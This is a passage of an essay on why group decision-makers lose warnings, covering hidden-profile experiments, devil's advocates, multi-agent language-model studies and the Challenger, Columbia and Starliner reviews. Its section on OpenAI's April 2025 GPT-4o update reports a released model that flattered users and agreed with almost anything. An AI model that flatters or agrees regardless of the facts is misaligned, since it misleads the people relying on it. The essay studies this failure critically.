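The gap between the first and last columns is the number of points lost because the facts were divided, and the gap between the last column and 100 is the number lost by using the facts badly. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 34 points to the first problem and 12 to the second. GPT-4.1-mini lost 5 and 45, so perfect disclosure would have helped it very little. Discussion helped even when the agents had nothing left to disclose, since all four models did better in a group with all the facts than alone with them. Wang and colleagues think this is because talking gave the agents a chance to notice errors. They had turned off the models' internal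 reasoning, so the same models might use the facts better in normal operation.

Babu and colleagues found something similar when they had agents choose between travel plans by weighing several travellers' preferences. Agents with every fact but no discussion were right only 37% of the time, compared with 50% for those that started with the facts divided among them and took turns to speak. The best controller raised this to 67%.

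Wang and colleagues also gave some groups a solver, a program that calculates the best plan from what an agent currently believes about the resources. In GPT-5.1's groups, the solver's last proposal averaged 96.7 points, so the agents had evidently learned nearly everything they needed from one another. Their final plans averaged only 76.1. The agents tended to redo the calculation themselves, and they never adopted the solver's last proposal exactly in any of the 60 tasks. On a simpler task, planning a menu, they adopted it 86% of the time.

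Disclosure is therefore nearly enough for language models on tasks like those in HiddenBench, where the pooled facts rule out the wrong options. It is not enough when the group must still calculate or weigh many small considerations. The human experiments fit this pattern, but they also suggest that people who share a wrong first preference can keep it even after stating enough evidence to overturn it.

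Reviewing the bolt test could be either kind of task. If the board accepts that the test rules out Friday's launch, its members only need to hear about it. If they count it as one point among many, they will still launch the capsule even if the inspector reports the test in full.

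## Whether appointed dissenters help

A board can also assign dissent by appointing someone, usually called a devil's advocate, to argue against the launch. Authentic dissent comes from someone who believes the objection, as the inspector does. The Catholic Church began using devil's advocates in 1587 to test candidates for sainthood, according to the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). It abolished the office in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa, it heard from a real opponent, the writer Christopher Hitchens.

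An appointed dissenter can help a group heed a warning that only one member knows about. This requires that disagreement bring out facts or make people weigh them better, even when the dissenter is only playing a role.

### Groups that disagree from the start

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose a pilot for an airline. The best of the four candidates had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. Each member saw only six attributes per candidate. The best candidate looked worst because members saw three good and three bad attributes for that candidate, but four good and two bad for each of the others. Participants memorised their facts and privately named a favourite. The researchers then formed groups according to those favourites, told each group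 that its members had different information, and asked for a unanimous decision.

| Members' favourites before discussion | Groups choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Different candidates, none of them the best | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Different candidates, with one member favouring the best | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Any (every member had full information) | 19 of 19 (100%) |

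Disagreement seems to have helped even when everybody was wrong, though the difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant. It didn't matter whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in 1985, but at most 27% of their groups started with the intended mix of preferences. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for preferences first. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, groups with one dissenter talked longer and learned more from each other than unanimous groups, but only 5% of the groups with a dissenter chose the best candidate. The evidence in that task was less lopsided, so a group probably had to discuss more of it to identify the best candidate.

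A board that includes the inspector is most like the groups in which one member favoured the best candidate. The inspector has a stronger case than those members did, because none of them could prove the answer from their own facts. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to favour the best candidate, so those who favoured that candidate may also have been better judges.

### Sincere and appointed critics

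Nobody had appointed the dissenters in that experiment, but Nemeth compared sincere and appointed dissenters directly. In the first study, participants sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. They all favoured a low sum. The messages they read were scripted, and in some groups one member argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. People who faced the sincere dissenter later listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting what they already believed.

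A second study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. People who faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions to a management problem than people who faced any of the three. The advantage disappeared when the experimenter had asked the critic to play the role, even if everyone knew she believed what she argued.

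A chair who hears that the inspector has doubts should therefore be careful about asking them to play devil's advocate, because the others may then treat the bolt test as part of the role. Nemeth suggests that people don't engage with a role-player as they would with a real dissenter because they know they can't change the role-player's mind.

In the second study, though, the "sincere" dissenter was an accomplice typing from a script. The experiment compared what listeners believed about the critic, so it can't show whether sincerity matters when listeners are mistaken about it. Neither study had a hidden fact to find or a right answer to reach. The identical scripts also removed one likely weakness of real devil's advocates, who can struggle to argue well for something they don't believe, according to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*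 (2026).

Other evidence is more favorable to devil's advocacy. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews in which it improved group decisions, though they note that the more structured discussion might explain the improvement. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared it with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also argues for an alternative plan. Among 25 groups, those using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. That comparison can't show whether either method is better than an ordinary discussion.

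*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports the most relevant result for a safety board. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from seeking mainly information that supported the option they favoured. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that devil's advocacy still reduced this one-sided search somewhat. An appointed critic is probably better than none, but a poor substitute for a member who actually disagrees.

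### Adversarial agents in HiddenBench

The comparison is easier to run with language models because an instruction can turn any agent into a critic. Li and colleagues told some of the agents in groups of four to be adversarial and dissent. The table shows the share of agents that ended with the right answer.

| | No adversary | One | Two | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 49% | 34% | 38% |
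| GPT-4.1-mini | 33% | 36% | 56% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 28% | 36% | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 89% | 31% | 36% | 28% |

A fifth model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, did best with three adversaries, at 78%, compared with 67% with none. No number of adversaries suited every model.

These averages include the adversary's own answer, which makes them harder to interpret. An agent told to oppose a wrong majority may pick the right option simply by disagreeing. But if GPT-4.1's adversary had always been right and the other three agents had stayed at 23%, the average would have been 43%. The actual average was higher, so the others must have improved at least a little. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, an adversary that was always wrong would have lowered the average only to 67% if the others had been unaffected. The average was actually 31%, so the other three were right at most 41% of the time, which means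 the adversary had talked them out of the right answer or kept them from finding it.

I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

 

Li and colleagues used three tasks, and every percentage for the models other than GPT-4.1 is a multiple of 1/36, which is consistent with nine groups of four. Gemini-2.5-Flash also started from an unusually high score, compared with its 55% on the whole benchmark. Still, it improved greatly under the protocol in which agents exchanged facts before deciding, so asking members for facts may be safer than telling them to disagree.

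### The Catfish Agent

*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested assigned dissent on medical questions. Several models play specialists, and a moderator makes the final diagnosis. An extra model, the Catfish Agent, challenges early agreement, pushing harder the faster the others agree.

On a set of hard exam questions, GPT-4o agents were right 36% of the time without the Catfish Agent and 50% with it. Accuracy was 39% when the Catfish Agent challenged only the moderator and 44% when it challenged only the team. Silent agreement, in which no agent responds during the discussion, fell from 21 of 34 team discussions to 6 of 35.

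Some of that fall comes from the setup itself, because a direct challenge invites a reply. The accuracy gain is more interesting, but the agents usually got these questions wrong. If the first answer is right only 36% of the time, a critic who objects to everything will be right to object nearly two-thirds of the time. Most proposals that reach a launch board are sound, so the same critic would usually be wrong there. A rival method called AFlow, which searches for a good sequence of steps, also reached 48% on the same questions with the same model.

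In one published case, a team treating a woman with kidney disease wanted to replace one of her drugs. The critic, called the Catfish Agent, objected that her blood pressure was still above target and suggested adding amlodipine, which was the right answer. It could raise this objection itself because her blood pressure was in the question that every agent had read. A critic on the launch board who has never heard of the bolt test could not raise an objection based on it.

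### New arguments for the same conclusion

A model told to disagree may also produce text that only sounds like disagreement. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) had groups of five agents discuss a false claim, such as that Napoleon was abnormally short, as though it were settled. After four turns, the system gave them the correct information. In one condition, a monitor also measured the similarity of the agents' messages and, when it was too high, prompted each agent to name a different flaw or blind spot in the consensus.

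With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the share of groups that gave up the false claim by 17.7 percentage points. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the share stayed at 26% to 27%, though the messages became more varied. In a sample that Arman examined closely, 94% of Gemini's responses to the request gave a new argument for the same false conclusion, compared with 24% of GPT-4o-mini's. Similarly, board members asked for flaws might mention the weather and the customer's patience, yet each still conclude that Friday is the best day.

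Giving the GPT-4o-mini agents fixed, contrasting personas to keep them disagreeing worked no better, and lowered their recovery rate by eight points. Both models are old by late 2026, and they reacted so differently that neither is much of a guide to how a newer model would react.

Some models do not keep to their assigned role. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), which simulated the drafting of a constitution, an agent assigned to be the adversary agreed with the others during the debate. *When Roles Fail* (2026) found that models assigned to defend political statements sometimes abandoned or reversed the role when the facts contradicted their assigned position. Models assigned to criticise held their position better.

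### Making room for a warning

Suppose the chair appoints the software lead as the dissenter. The software lead, who knows nothing about Tuesday's test, can question the forecast or the five earlier flights but can't tell the board that a bolt failed. The appointment could still help if it keeps the meeting going until the inspector speaks, prompts a useful question, or makes objecting feel less risky. Asking "Has any part failed a test this week?" would probably reveal the bolt failure. Asking "What has changed since the last flight?" might even reveal some of the clues about the sealant.

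How much of the benefit is just extra time? In the pilot experiment, unanimous groups talked for 15.2 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of their facts. Groups that disagreed talked for 25.8 minutes and mentioned 71%. If each fact had the same constant chance per minute of coming up, the unanimous groups would have mentioned

1 − 0.46^(25.8/15.2) = 0.73

of their facts in the longer time. The extra minutes could therefore account for all the extra facts.

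The same calculation for facts about the best candidate predicts a rise from 46% to 65%. Groups reached 58% when nobody favoured that candidate and 77% when somebody did. Having a member who favoured the best candidate seems to have drawn out relevant facts more than disagreement alone did. This is a rough estimate, and causation may run the other way, since groups with more to say will talk for longer.

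Time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite studies in which groups discussed more without deciding better. They also found that unanimous groups repeated facts that supported their first preference nearly twice as often as facts that did not, whereas groups that disagreed repeated both kinds much more evenly.

A critic may also free others to speak. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist), Nemeth argues that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, so one challenger "actually liberates people", even if the challenger is wrong. If members then became less likely to withhold their doubts, the group could fall below the threshold under which, in Mansuri and colleagues' model, a correct minority can grow.

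Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this in 24 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior". In one version, a language model regularly posted counterarguments. In the other, the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The counterarguments improved the atmosphere and members' satisfaction. Relaying objections increased juniors' participation but made them feel less safe and less satisfied. The experiment concerned how members experienced the discussion, so we cannot infer from it whether more warnings would have changed a decision. An inspector who used such a channel would also lose an advantage, because the board would not know that the objection came from the person who ran the test.

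Most of these experiments can't show whether a dissenter helps by prompting a search for facts or just by delaying agreement. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, for example, combined devil's-advocate messages with summaries and nudges. A better test would compare groups that have an appointed critic with groups that must talk for the same length of time without one. If both brought out the same number of unshared facts, the critic would help only by prolonging the discussion, and a minimum meeting length would work as well. Researchers would have to count the facts mentioned, because agreement is a poor guide to how many came out. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that discussions among models lost up to 72% of the critical facts while the agents' positions converged.

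The researchers could also repeat the comparison after giving every member all the facts. Any remaining benefit would have to come from weighing those facts better. They could tell the critic about the failed bolt in half of the groups to see how much the results depend on what the critic knows. In every version, they should score the other members' votes separately from the critic's. They should also include safe launches, so that a critic who causes false alarms doesn't look like a good one.

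## Whether real review boards lose warnings in the same way

Most people in the hidden-profile experiments were students choosing among imaginary candidates, and they had little reason to care who got the job. Professionals might do better because they know which facts matter in their field, they are used to working with colleagues from other specialities, and their mistakes can kill people.

### Physicians diagnosing together

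In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians two invented medical cases. All three physicians received some of the facts about each patient, and the researchers divided the rest among them. As the sampling model predicts, the physicians were more likely to discuss shared facts than unshared ones. They also brought up the shared facts earlier. The order may matter as much as the number of facts discussed, because a team that hears the shared facts first can settle on a diagnosis before the unshared ones come up, much as students in the professorship experiment settled on a favourite.

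The team leaders repeated far more of the case information than other members did, and they repeated unshared facts at a rising rate as the discussion went on. Larson and colleagues took this as a sign that leaders manage the group's information. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests another reason why senior people mention unshared facts more readily. Group members think better of each other's abilities when they mention things the others already know. A junior inspector might talk about the weather forecast, which the others already know, partly to seem competent. Experts and leaders don't need to improve their image, so they can raise something unfamiliar.

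A second study, *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), found that teams made more accurate diagnoses when they pooled more of their unshared information. Pooling more shared information did not improve accuracy. Repeating either kind of information didn't improve it either, although repetition did affect the bias in the diagnoses. This agrees with the meta-analysis of 65 studies. A leader who keeps returning to the inspector's test may stop the team from forgetting it without helping them judge it any better.

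Neither result shows how often doctors fail when the shared facts mislead them. Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams* with 24 teams, each with a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student. The members separately watched different versions of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient. In half the cases, the right diagnosis depended on information that appeared in only one of the tapes. Teams misdiagnosed these cases significantly more often than the control cases (p < 0.01). The review *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* reports that the participants' experience did not significantly affect accuracy, but 24 teams are too few to rule out a modest effect.

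Medical training evidently doesn't remove the problem. But the researchers assembled these teams for the study, and a student who saw the crucial tape may not have realised its importance. On a ward, colleagues usually know who took the patient's history, and any of them can ask the patient again.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the evening before the launch from the testimony of those involved.

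The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers in Utah thought that cold rubber would seal too slowly, and the company's representative at the launch site arranged a teleconference, which 34 people eventually joined. The engineers presented their charts, and Robert Lund, their vice president, recommended not launching below 53°F. The warning was the reason for the call, and nobody neglected or withheld it.

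The listeners gave it little weight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said that the 53°F flight had let much more soot past the first seal than other flights had. Somebody replied that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters there, objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch.

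Lund and Boisjoly both testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed, so they had to show the seals would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that even an engineer who was right couldn't have met that standard. Five of the seals held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

Better evidence was available in the flight records, but the participants had compared only the flights with damaged seals. The commission later counted all of them. Seals had suffered damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been

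(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) = 0.0033

or about one in 300. In this respect, Boisjoly's warning was like the sealant. The facts that would have made it convincing were scattered, and nobody had put them together.

Hardy also said that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection, which gave the company something close to a veto. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break that lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that they were making no progress. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch, and the engineers had no power within the company to block that decision.

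When the call resumed, Stanley Reinartz of Marshall asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly disagreed but saw no point in arguing further, and anyone listening from another site could have taken the silence for agreement. The commission concluded that at least some of Marshall's own engineers also had doubts, although Hardy remembered no disagreement among the advisers he had consulted during the break.

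The warning then had to travel up to the people who would decide.

| | What they had heard by the time of the launch |
|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz, managers at Marshall | The engineers' case and Thiokol's reversal, but not the argument during the break |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold, but the company now recommended launching |
| Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager | Nothing about the objection |
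| Jesse Moore, head of space flight, and Gene Thomas, launch director | Nothing about the objection |

Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the used boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings because he thought they were a matter for his own level of management, which had already settled it. Lucas asked about the problem at five the next morning and saw a signed recommendation to launch. By then, the managers were passing on the conclusion without the disagreement, much as the short memories in Imel and colleagues' experiments could leave out the facts that mattered.

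The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts, and Thomas testified similarly. They said this after seven people had died, so we should discount their certainty somewhat. Mulloy and Hardy had heard the engineers' case and still supported the launch. But Aldrich and Moore had not spent the evening arguing for the launch, so they might have been more open to the engineers' case.

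A second warning became weaker before it reached Aldrich that morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might fly up and damage the heat shield. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division from California, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA knew Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. One of them, Robert Glaysher, told the meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly." Aldrich remembered hearing about a small extra risk that nobody could quantify, with no request to stop. The commission agreed that the recommendation was ambiguous and found that the ice had not caused the accident.

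### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Five days into the flight, an engineering manager told the mission management team, "As everybody knows, we took a hit." But nobody knew how badly the foam had damaged the wing, and several engineers wanted the wing photographed in orbit.

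The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in an account reproduced by Spaceflight Now, counted three requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. The first request came the day after launch. Analysts reviewing the launch films could see the strike but not its effect, so their chair requested images from Wayne Hale, a manager who knew how to get them from the military. Hale agreed to look into it. That Sunday, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, e-mailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, but never received an answer.

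Two more requests followed on the Tuesday, through different channels. The next day Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who needed the images. None of the managers she asked said they needed them, and she had the request cancelled without reaching the engineers who had made it.

Several people shared this concern and several of them spoke up, so the sampling model would have predicted a good chance of success. It failed anyway, partly because they spoke to different managers. Nobody compared their requests, which together would have looked like a group of specialists asking for the same thing.

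Managers had also decided early that the strike was not a safety issue, and told colleagues so on the Friday, before anyone had begun to analyse the damage. At the following Tuesday's meeting, the team discussed the orbiter's excess weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before the foam. Ham then said there was not much they could do about it during the flight. According to the board's report (CAIB, 2003), most of Ham's questions about the strike concerned the next mission, which Ham would help manage and which a serious foam problem could delay.

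The engineers also made misjudgments. Their computer model predicted that the foam would have gone deeper than the thickness of the heat-shield tiles. They discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in tests, but those tests had used far smaller debris. The board's best estimate was that the foam had 400 times the volume of that debris. One of the 15 possible foam paths the engineers considered hit the leading edge of the wing at 21 degrees. Tests with ice suggested that any impact above 15 degrees would break through. The engineers concluded that the edge would have held because foam is less dense than ice, but the edge had broken. The managers never received a full account of these assumptions, so they could not question them.

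The laboratory tasks have no equivalent of this failure. Nobody at NASA knew that there was a hole in the wing, so no procedure for sharing facts could have revealed it. The engineers asked for an inspection and were refused, and the group lost their reason for wanting one.

Furniss wrote in FlightGlobal during the inquiry that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome. The board later judged that NASA might have rescued the crew with another shuttle, Atlantis, if it had recognised the damage early enough and everything had gone right.

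### Starliner

No one died in the most recent case. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and NASA spent much of the summer deciding whether the crew could safely return in it. NASA released an independent team's investigation in February 2026. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, about how the organisations had worked.

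Many of them described meetings in which it was hard to object. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators' finding that programme leaders seemed to have taken a position before hearing everyone, which led to "organizational silence." One interviewee recalled people asking "Why bother?" because the person in charge was going in one direction. Another compared opposing the leaders' position to "pushing a rock uphill." Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Lund and Boisjoly had described the same reversal in 1986.

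The objectors still got their way. People outside the programme intervened to make sure that engineers did more analysis before the final decision, and in September NASA brought the capsule back empty. The astronauts returned in another spacecraft the following March. The complaints therefore don't show that the warnings were lost. Delivering the warnings was slow and unpleasant, and the investigators' evidence that people stayed silent comes from memories of a bitter dispute.

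An earlier warning had less effect. The Space Review reports that tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 showed the thrusters could overheat. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk for the crewed one without resolving the problem. NASA's administrator wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) that investigators of the earlier flights had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly." Many people knew about these failures. The schedule probably made matters worse, since the planned launch was less than six months away in 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight.

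### A model release at OpenAI

Companies that build language models also hold reviews before a release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and the company began to withdraw the update within days. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), some expert testers had thought before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the results of automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

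The testers had disclosed their concern and it reached the decision-makers, but like Boisjoly's, it carried less weight than the measurements. It was also vague, because the testers had noticed a change in tone but none had explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI's release tests did not include one for flattery, so no measurement could have confirmed the concern.

The favourable results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because people tend to like being flattered, and so the fault that bothered the testers could have raised the scores in the user trial. A board should ask whether it would have seen the same good result if the warning were true. This is the company's own account of its mistake, though, and no outside inquiry has taken testimony from the testers.

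### Warnings that came to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the Challenger launch differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a book that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* draws on to re-examine the teleconference. On Vaughan's account, NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to see damaged O-rings as normal. When a shuttle came back with an eroded seal, engineers studied the damage, found reasons to think the joint still had a safe margin, and recommended flying again. Each safe return seemed to prove them right, and they judged the next case of damage by what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it could happen without anybody concealing a fact or knowingly taking a reckless risk.

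Much of the Rogers Commission's evidence fits this account. The commission wrote that managers first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk." Aldrich testified that the booster managers had not classed erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have brought it to his office. In 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row. Even Boisjoly told the commission that he had been comfortable flying in ordinary temperatures. He objected to the cold because it was outside past experience.

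The foam has a similar history. After a piece hit a booster in October 2002, NASA declined for the first time to class such a loss as an in-flight anomaly. CAIB reports that managers then accepted an argument that it was safe to keep flying. During Columbia's last mission, Ham called that argument "lousy" in an e-mail, though she had attended the meeting where managers accepted it and had not questioned it. She may have kept a doubt to herself at the time or formed it later, but the e-mail doesn't show which.

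A run of successes is also poor evidence about a rare failure. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had carried a 10% chance of disaster, the first 24 would still all have succeeded about 8% of the time (0.9^24 = 0.08). With a 3% chance, all 24 would have succeeded nearly half the time. The earlier flights had also all launched in warmer weather.

The commission thought that the launch would probably not have gone ahead if everyone had known all the facts. If Vaughan is right, a fully informed group might well have launched anyway, because its members had all learned to read those facts as harmless. Sixteen people from Marshall were on the teleconference, and Marshall's managers still supported the launch, which favours Vaughan's view. But Thiokol's engineers had lived through the same history and recognised the danger. Normalisation seems the better explanation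 for why NASA was still flying with those joints in 1986. It explains less well why Aldrich heard that night about the recovery ships but not about the seals, unless Mulloy left the seals out because they no longer seemed worth mentioning, which is consistent with his testimony.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Investigators wrote about these reviews because something had gone wrong, so it is hard to learn from them how boards usually behave. Suppose two organisations, one careful and one careless, each hear 1,000 objections, of which 50 concern real hazards. The careful organisation overrules five of the 50, the careless one overrules 45, and an accident follows each time. An investigator who studies only accidents will find an overruled objection behind every one of them in both organisations. The investigator will also learn nothing about the 950 mistaken objections, or how many launches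 each organisation delayed because of them.

Knowing the outcome also affects which warnings seem important. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, gave three reasons for delaying Challenger that night: the O-rings, the ice on the pad and the rough seas. Only the O-rings contributed to the accident, and they are the reason people remember. If ice had caused the accident, Rockwell's ambiguous statement might now be the famous example of an ignored warning.

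Starliner shows the reverse. Another thruster failed while the capsule was returning without its crew, leaving only one thruster, with no backup, to control movement in one direction. The investigators concluded that losing that one too would have killed anyone on board. It kept working and the capsule landed. Had the astronauts been inside, they would probably have got home safely, and the managers who wanted to bring them back in it would have seemed right, even though the objection would have been just as sound.

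Hindsight distorts judgments more than findings of fact. Mulloy and Aldrich gave the same answer about whether Mulloy had told Aldrich about the O-rings. But anyone who now judges whether Aldrich should have found the engineers convincing already knows what happened next.

To get a fair sample, researchers would choose review meetings at random before anyone knew how they would turn out, instead of starting from accidents. The sample would then include routine launches, postponements and cancellations. Before each meeting, members would privately write down what they knew and how they would vote. The researchers would record the discussion and keep any summary that reached the final decision-maker, to see where each concern was dropped. Engineers who didn't know the outcome would then judge which concerns had been sound. When a board stopped a launch, someone would have to test the suspect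 part to find out whether the objection was right. Writing concerns down might encourage members to raise them, so some boards should meet as usual and answer the questions afterwards.

The sample would also have to be large. If one review in a hundred involved a real hazard that only one member knew about, 1,000 reviews would include about ten such cases. If boards lost five of the ten warnings, the true rate of loss could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Hospitals hold enough case meetings for such a study, but crewed launches are too rare.

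For launch boards, a rehearsal would be more practical. Researchers could give one member of a real board an invented report of a failed test during a simulated review, much as Christensen and colleagues put crucial information on one of three tapes. The members would have their usual colleagues, chair and paperwork. The researchers would know the right answer in advance, and in some rehearsals they could use a failure that didn't matter, to see whether the board could tell which failures did.

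## Whether board rules that protect dissent work

Some organisations have written rules that may let a member who disagrees with a decision take the matter to a more senior manager, refuse to sign a document, or vote without first seeing how colleagues vote. Nearly all of these rules depend on somebody already having an objection. They could help an inspector who knows that a bolt failed, but they offer little to four people who each know one harmless-looking fact about a sealant, because no single fact gives any of them a reason to object.

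### NASA's formal dissent

NASA (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher-level managers to review promptly. Until 2020, NASA called this a dissenting opinion.

Suppose the inspector has told the board about the bolt test and the board still wants to launch. The inspector and the flight director then write a joint memo setting out both positions. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* allows them to present their views orally instead if time is short, with all the affected organisations in the room. They take the disagreement to the next level of management, and NASA requires notice to reach at least two levels above the original decision. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* require management to document its decision, send it to the dissenter and keep it in the project's records.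 An inspector who still disagrees can appeal one level at a time, up to the head of the agency.

The procedure mainly protects the later steps of a warning's path. Because the memo is joint, the flight director cannot summarise the objection without the inspector seeing the summary. Because higher levels are notified, a manager can no longer treat the objection as a matter for his own level, as one did with the O-rings before the Challenger launch. The objection leads to another review rather than a veto, so the launch may still go ahead. A mistaken dissent therefore takes up some senior managers' time, and perhaps delays the flight briefly, but doesn't cancel it.

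NASA also has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, their chain of authority is separate from programme management's, and both chains lead to the Administrator. If the inspector works in the safety chain and the flight director in the programme chain, their dispute moves up a level in each, and the inspector's superiors are not the people who promised the customer a Friday launch. The technical authorities also guide dissents through the procedure. When NASA reviewed the arrangement in 2018, it kept its existing model of independent funding for the technical authorities and decided to improve the dissent process, according to its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018).

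How much could a right of appeal add? In the earlier illustration, a warning survived all five steps 11% of the time. If the rule guarantees that it stays in the record, a stated warning persuades the board and counts in the decision with a chance of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Including the inspector's chances of noticing and stating the problem, a second hearing like the first brings the total to

0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.23

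More appeals would raise this further, but never above 45%, because the inspector fails to notice or mention the problem in the other 55% of cases. If people who used the procedure seemed to suffer for it, so that the chance of speaking fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the total would drop back to 11%.

The warning may not have the same chance at the second hearing as at the first. A senior manager who knows that the board rejected it has a reason to reject it too. But someone who has not spent months preparing for Friday may judge the test more fairly, as the students who had not yet named a favourite did in the professorship experiment.

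It is hard to say how well the procedure works in practice. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges past accidents in which people held technically sound views that "were never heard by decision-makers", and tells managers to seek out dissent. The Starliner dispute is the best recent test. The objectors won with help from outside the programme, which is roughly the purpose of an independent authority, but this does not show that a formal dissent produced the result. The people who saw no point in objecting already had a right of appeal, which the agency had offered since at least 2008.

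I suspect the right to appeal does some good even when nobody uses it, because a manager who knows an objection can be taken to someone more senior has more reason to answer it properly. We couldn't detect that effect by counting formal dissents.

### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has published some figures. Its staff can dissent through two main procedures, depending on whether the agency has settled its position.

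NRC's non-concurrence process applies while a document is still in review. An employee who disagrees with the document can decline to sign off on it and have the agency consider the reasons. NRC says the process is meant to ensure that a differing view is "heard, understood, and considered". Once the agency has an established position, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion. NRC also has an open-door policy for taking a concern to a manager. The inspector would use non-concurrence before the board signed the launch approval and a differing professional opinion afterward.

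NRC (2014) reported that staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, or two to three a year. One filer withdrew, and the agency had issued decisions on 24. These counts don't show how often the agency agreed with the filer or whether the filer was right. Two or three cases a year is very few for an agency with several thousand employees. Staff may settle nearly all their disagreements informally, or they may be afraid to file.

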